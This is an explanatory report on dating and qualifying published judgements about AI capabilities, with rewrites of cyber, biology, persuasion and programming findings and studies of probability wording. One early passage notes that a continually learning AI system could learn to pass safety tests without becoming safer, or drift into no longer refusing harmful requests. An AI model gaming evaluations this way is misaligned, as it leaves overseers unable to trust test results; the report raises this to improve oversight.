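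The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests such limits on drift, along with detailed logs of what a system has learned, but regards none of these ideas as fully developed. A system could learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer, so developers would have to keep the test sessions out of the data it learns from. They would also have to choose a measure of drift that picks up dangerous changes, since a system could answer nearly every ordinary question as before and still have stopped refusing harmful requests in one narrow area.

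In January 2026 the initiative judged that continual learning had not arrived at scale in frontier models and was still fairly far off by the standards of AI. Developers and regulators may therefore have some time to work out these triggers, although that judgement is now almost a year old.

### What expiry dates cost

Every expiry date creates work, and Iacono points out that a full rerun after each new model would be expensive and often unnecessary. Tests also differ widely in the money, people and time they need. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest network cost $168 in model usage, while the laboratory trial of novices needed 153 people and eight weeks. A sensible compromise is to run cheap tests on every major model and repeat an expensive trial only when the results of the cheap tests have changed a lot.

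Assessors can also save work by concentrating their reviews on judgements about what AI can't do. "No model can cross this simulated network" needs an expiry date, but "a model has crossed this simulated network" rarely does, because later models usually keep abilities that earlier ones have shown. Warnings about risk also need review dates, because risk can fall when defences improve.

People may ignore the date, just as many dropped "early 2025" when they retold METR's programming trial. If nobody has the money or staff to renew a judgement, even careful readers can end up without a current one. They should then treat the question as open, because the expiry of a judgement that a model is safe or dangerous doesn't show that the opposite is true.

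The most serious drawback of an expiry date is probably that it gives false reassurance until it arrives. A reader who sees "valid until August" may not check for changes before then, even if a much stronger model appears in May. Wording such as "review by August, or when a model passes this test" reduces the problem, but only if someone is responsible for watching. Very short periods would reduce it further but make judgements less useful. A hospital planning three years of security spending gets little help from an assessment that lapses every month.

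Expiry dates can also lead people to discard good evidence. Iacono argues that a 500-day-old study may still be the best source on the system it tested, while a 20-day-old benchmark result can mislead if the researchers describe it as a fact about "AI". The expiry date should therefore apply to the conclusion about current systems, not to the data behind it, which researchers need to measure how fast AI is improving.

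## Rewriting published judgements so that they last

An expiry date is of little use if readers can't tell which system a judgement covers or what the testers found. It helps to write the parts of a judgement in a fixed order, with the measurements first and the conclusions after them:

1. Name the system, down to the exact version, and the date of the test.
2. Give the result and the elicitation, such as the tools, prompts and number of attempts.
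3. Say which other systems the conclusion covers, and why.
4. Give the rate of progress, if anyone has measured it.
5. State the conditions, with a sign that would show they had failed.
6. Attach a probability, as a number, and a time frame.
7. Say when to look again, with a date and a trigger.

A writer who only wants to report a test can stop after step 2, because those facts don't go out of date. The remaining steps are for anyone who draws a wider conclusion.

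One sentence can include many of these parts. In a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI gave its February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months. The same sentence included the success rate (80%), the start of the trend (late 2024) and the token limit (2.5 million). When two newer models beat the trend, AISI wrote that it was "unclear whether this represents a new, faster trend", which warned readers not to rely too heavily on the old rate.

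### The VERSIO-AI checklist

VERSIO-AI, the checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose for academic papers, covers the early steps in more detail. It has 13 items:

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| The model | 1. Exact version; 2. Provider and means of access; 3. Dates of the test |
| Context | 4. The model's rank within its family, and why the researchers chose it; 5. The kind of capability claimed; 6. What they compared it with |
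| Set-up | 7. Reasoning mode on or off; 8. Reasoning effort; 9. Tools and search; 10. Scaffold; 11. Prompts |
| Interpretation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. Whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

Item 5 covers whether a paper's claim is about the best AI available, AI in ordinary use or one class of model. Researchers who test GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, can pass this item with a claim about ordinary use but not with one about the best AI available.

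Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers without review if they don't state the exact version, the kind of claim and, where it applies, the reasoning mode. They estimate that supplying all three would take about two sentences. But under the checklist's separate specification, journals would reject papers that lack the exact version or the test date. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't reconciled these rules. Journals could ask for all four items, since a date adds only a few words and readers need it to judge how old the evidence is.

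It is hard to say which items change a conclusion most. In the worked example on SWE-bench Verified, a model keeps 53% of its score with a worse scaffold, 69% without tools and 90% with weaker reasoning. Applied separately, these factors would reduce the starting score of 80.8% to about 43%, 56% and 73%. Neither the scaffold nor the tools are among the items that would get a paper rejected. However, the scaffold comparison also switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the tools comparison switches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, so we can't tell from this example how much of the loss comes from the set-up.

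The answer probably depends on the type of task. A better scaffold greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's score on exploiting software flaws, while far more computing power hardly changed models' scores on medical conversations. For software and hacking, a reader should look first for the scaffold and tools.

No item covers how long a conclusion should hold or when someone should check it again. A paper could therefore meet all 13 requirements and still leave its readers with an outdated judgement a year later.

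### A forecast about automated attacks

The indented rewrites below are illustrations, and none of the organisations concerned wrote or approved them. Each rewrite uses only facts available when the original appeared.

In May 2025 the NCSC called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely "to 2027", and said skilled attackers would have to stay involved. A manager could have inferred that every serious attack before 2027, or even 2028, would involve a skilled person.

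> As of May 2025, the NCSC judges that, before the end of 2027, AI is unlikely (25–35%) to carry out an advanced attack on a real organisation from start to finish without human direction. A technical surprise is likely (55–75%) and could overturn this judgement. The NCSC will review it by May 2026, or as soon as an AI model crosses a whole simulated network unaided.

In the rewrite, "to 2027" means the end of that year, and "development" means that someone suffers such an attack, not just that someone builds the ability to carry one out. Both terms were ambiguous in the original, and the NCSC's analysts may have meant something else. The rewrite also leaves out the unqualified sentence about skilled attackers.

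Claude Mythos Preview crossed a simulated network in April 2026. Under the rewritten wording, that would have reopened the judgement seven months before the NCSC published its next assessment. The rewrite would not have settled whether the Hugging Face break-in counted, because the agency never defined "advanced", and an editor can't define it without changing the forecast.

The same NCSC assessment states a condition more clearly in another judgement, which begins "Assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". Readers see the condition before the conclusion. The agency could have begun its forecast about automated attacks the same way.

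### A heading from the laboratory trial

The title and abstract of the novice biology trial date the models to mid-2025, but one of its headings gives no date: "LLM access did not significantly increase success across the viral reverse genetics workflow". Someone who copied only the heading could conclude that AI doesn't help amateurs make viruses.

> The leading AI models of mid-2025 did not measurably help novices complete three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. Researchers should repeat it once models make fewer mistakes when designing DNA.

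The heading also omits the "modest performance benefit" that Hong and colleagues mention in their abstract. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner than people without it. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of the group without AI, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable than the main one because it leaves out people who dropped out, and AI may have affected who stayed.

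The first two sentences of the rewrite remain true. The condition in the third has probably been met, since AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments. Readers can't learn from either the heading or the rewrite how novices would do with the models of December 2026, but the rewrite makes that limit clear.

### A one-word rating for persuasion

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a safety document, included the line "Persuasion Score: Medium". Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that this label came before the evidence and was simpler than the results. GPT-4o's text had only "marginally" crossed the threshold from low to medium risk, and its voice was rated low risk. A reader who saw only the label could have inferred that GPT-4o posed a medium persuasion risk in speech as well as in writing.

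> In tests published in August 2024, GPT-4o's writing narrowly crossed OpenAI's threshold for medium persuasion risk, but its voice did not. Its written messages were more persuasive than those of professional human writers in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall. Later versions of GPT-4o will need new tests.

The last sentence turned out to matter because the March 2025 version of GPT-4o proved more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although OpenAI had kept the name. The "medium" label became obsolete in April 2025, when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework, but a reader in 2026 can still understand "3 of 12 comparisons".

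### The slowdown among programmers

Becker and colleagues give the date and the tools in detail in their abstract, but it also contains the short clause "AI tooling slowed developers down", which anyone could quote as a general fact about programming.

> AI tools from early 2025, mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, made tasks take 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) for 16 experienced developers on large projects they knew well. Better models or better prompting could reverse this, even for the same developers.

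Both sentences draw on the original paper, and METR's follow-up, though unreliable, suggests that such a reversal has since happened.

METR (2025) says its staff debated whether to write "AI slowed down these developers" or only to stress the gap between what people expected and what happened. The word "these" is useful because it limits the result to a particular group.

Careful wording didn't stop people from misreporting the follow-up, in which the returning developers took 18% less time with AI. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes their result as "essentially unchanged" from the original 19% slowdown, while the posts that Bowley corrects presented it as an established gain. METR had written of a "speedup of -18%", which a reader could easily take for a slowdown, and that may be how the mistake in *Vibe Coding* arose. Writers can avoid this by putting the direction in words, as in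 "18% less time".

Becker and colleagues note that an earlier experiment had found that AI sped up a coding task by 56%. The task was to write a very basic web server that passed a set of automatic tests. A sentence that named the task would have given readers little reason to expect a similar gain on projects with a million lines of code.

### An alarming headline

In November 2026 the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The stated probability changed as the agency and journalists repeated the judgement. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) uses "will face" in the headline and "will likely face" in the first sentence. The headline of Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) uses "likely", which is a step below the agency's "highly likely".

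| Version | Wording | Probability on the official scale |
|---|---|---|
| The NCSC's judgement | "highly likely" | 80–90% |
| The NCSC's press release, headline | "facing" | None given; reads as certain |
| AsiaOne, headline | "will face" | None given; reads as certain |
| AsiaOne, first sentence | "will likely face" | 55–75% |
| Constantin, headline | "likely" | 55–75% |

The NCSC wrote one of the two headlines without a qualifier, so journalists were not the only ones to drop it. A more restrained version would be:

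> As of November 2026, the NCSC judges it highly likely (80–90%) that attackers will have used AI-powered malware in at least one ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by the end of 2028. This judgement does not cover how much damage such an attack would do.

The words "at least one" keep readers from imagining a wave of attacks, and the range shows that there may be none. If 2028 ends without such an attack, readers of the rewrite will know that the NCSC had allowed for this, while readers of the original headline would have reason to think the NCSC had been certain and wrong.

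The results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, need the same treatment. According to Constantin's headline, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the test "in five hours", roughly the time of its fastest run. A more representative sentence would be "With its safeguards off and no security team watching, GPT-6.2 Astra crossed a simulated network in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours."

A writer should also be wary of generalising from one test. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, raised the average success rate on its tests of whole attacks from 27% to 59%, but solved none of the hardest challenges in another set. Both "AI can now hack anything" and "AI still needs an expert" would be poor summaries of this evidence.

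### How people read probability words

The rewrites give numbers next to the official terms because people disagree widely about what the terms mean. Sherman Kent's CIA colleagues had all agreed to a sentence containing the phrase "a serious possibility", but when he asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how people interpret the UN climate panel's words for probability in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probabilities the panel had in mind. People tended to choose figures closer to 50% than the panel intended, so strong statements seemed weaker than they were meant to be. Their estimates also varied with their political views and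 their beliefs about climate change. When the researchers put numbers beside the words, people agreed more with each other and with the panel, whatever their politics. A later study by the same researchers and Michael Smithson found a similar pattern in 24 countries.

Numerical ranges help readers most when they appear right beside the probability terms they define. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), showed 924 people statements that used the official probability terms of American intelligence. With no definitions, 32% of people's interpretations matched the official ranges. This rose to only 66% when the range appeared in brackets beside the term. A link to a table of definitions, or a note that appeared when people hovered over the term, made little difference. The NCSC prints its scale near the start of its assessments, which is better than a link, but readers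 still have to remember it several pages later.

Another option is to define probability words better. Emily Ho, Budescu, Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the meanings that people, including intelligence analysts, already gave to these words. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones of the IPCC and of American and British intelligence. But any new scale would add to the number in use, whereas a bracketed range works with all of them.

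These experiments measured what people thought a word meant, not how they acted on it. An official might read "unlikely" as 40%, which is too high on the British scale, and still make no preparations. The studies also used statements about climate and security, so they are indirect evidence about how people read AI forecasts.

### Objections to careful wording

Many people will see only a headline, which has no room for seven parts. A writer can allow for this by making the date and the system the subject of the sentence:

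> The [system] of [date], with [tools and effort], [result] on [task].

"The leading AI models of mid-2025 did not measurably help novices in a laboratory trial" is short enough to repeat, and its date is part of the subject. A sentence still reads naturally if someone cuts a date from the end, but cutting it from the subject means rewriting the sentence. The titles of the programming trial and the novice biology trial both have this form.

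Dating a result doesn't always work. Birchtree remembered the programming trial as having shown that developers with AI were 20% slower, and said the result had been "all over the place". Becker and colleagues had put the date in the title but not in the shortest clause of the abstract. Writers therefore need to check for a date in every sentence that someone might quote alone, including those in headings, chart titles and press releases.

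Qualifying a judgement with a number, a defined event and a deadline makes it easier to score than a flat statement such as "AI can't run an attack alone". Vague qualifications, as in "AI may pose growing risks in some settings", do make a judgement impossible to refute. If an agency gives each of twenty independent events a 25–35% chance, about five to seven should happen, and readers can check the agency's record against that.

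Officials often ask for a plain answer, and some analysts fear that numbers will give them false confidence. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this concern on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were less accurate. The experiment supports giving officials numbers, but also suggests that analysts need training and a record of their past accuracy.

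A number can also make the right decision clearer than a word can. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a £5 million loss. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 20%. An official who hears "unlikely" may decide against it, but one who hears "25–35%" can see that it is worth buying anywhere in that range. The analyst can then put the advice first ("Buy the protection now") and the estimate after it.

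The hardest objection to answer is that rewriting is easy with hindsight. The rewrites use only facts known at the time, but someone still had to choose which ones to include. The trigger in the cyber security example is a test that an AI model later passed. The persuasion example includes a warning about new versions of GPT-4o, one of which proved more persuasive. A writer in 2024 or 2025 might have picked triggers that never fired.

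Some people worded their judgements carefully without hindsight. Becker and colleagues put a date in their paper's title before anyone knew how later tools would perform, and AISI limited its April 2026 finding to small, weakly defended networks eight months before it reported success on a hardened one. These examples show that careful wording is possible in advance, but they are too few to show how often it would prevent a misreading. A fairer test would be to rewrite a random sample of current judgements, show the original and rewritten versions to different readers a year later, and compare how many readers each version misleads.
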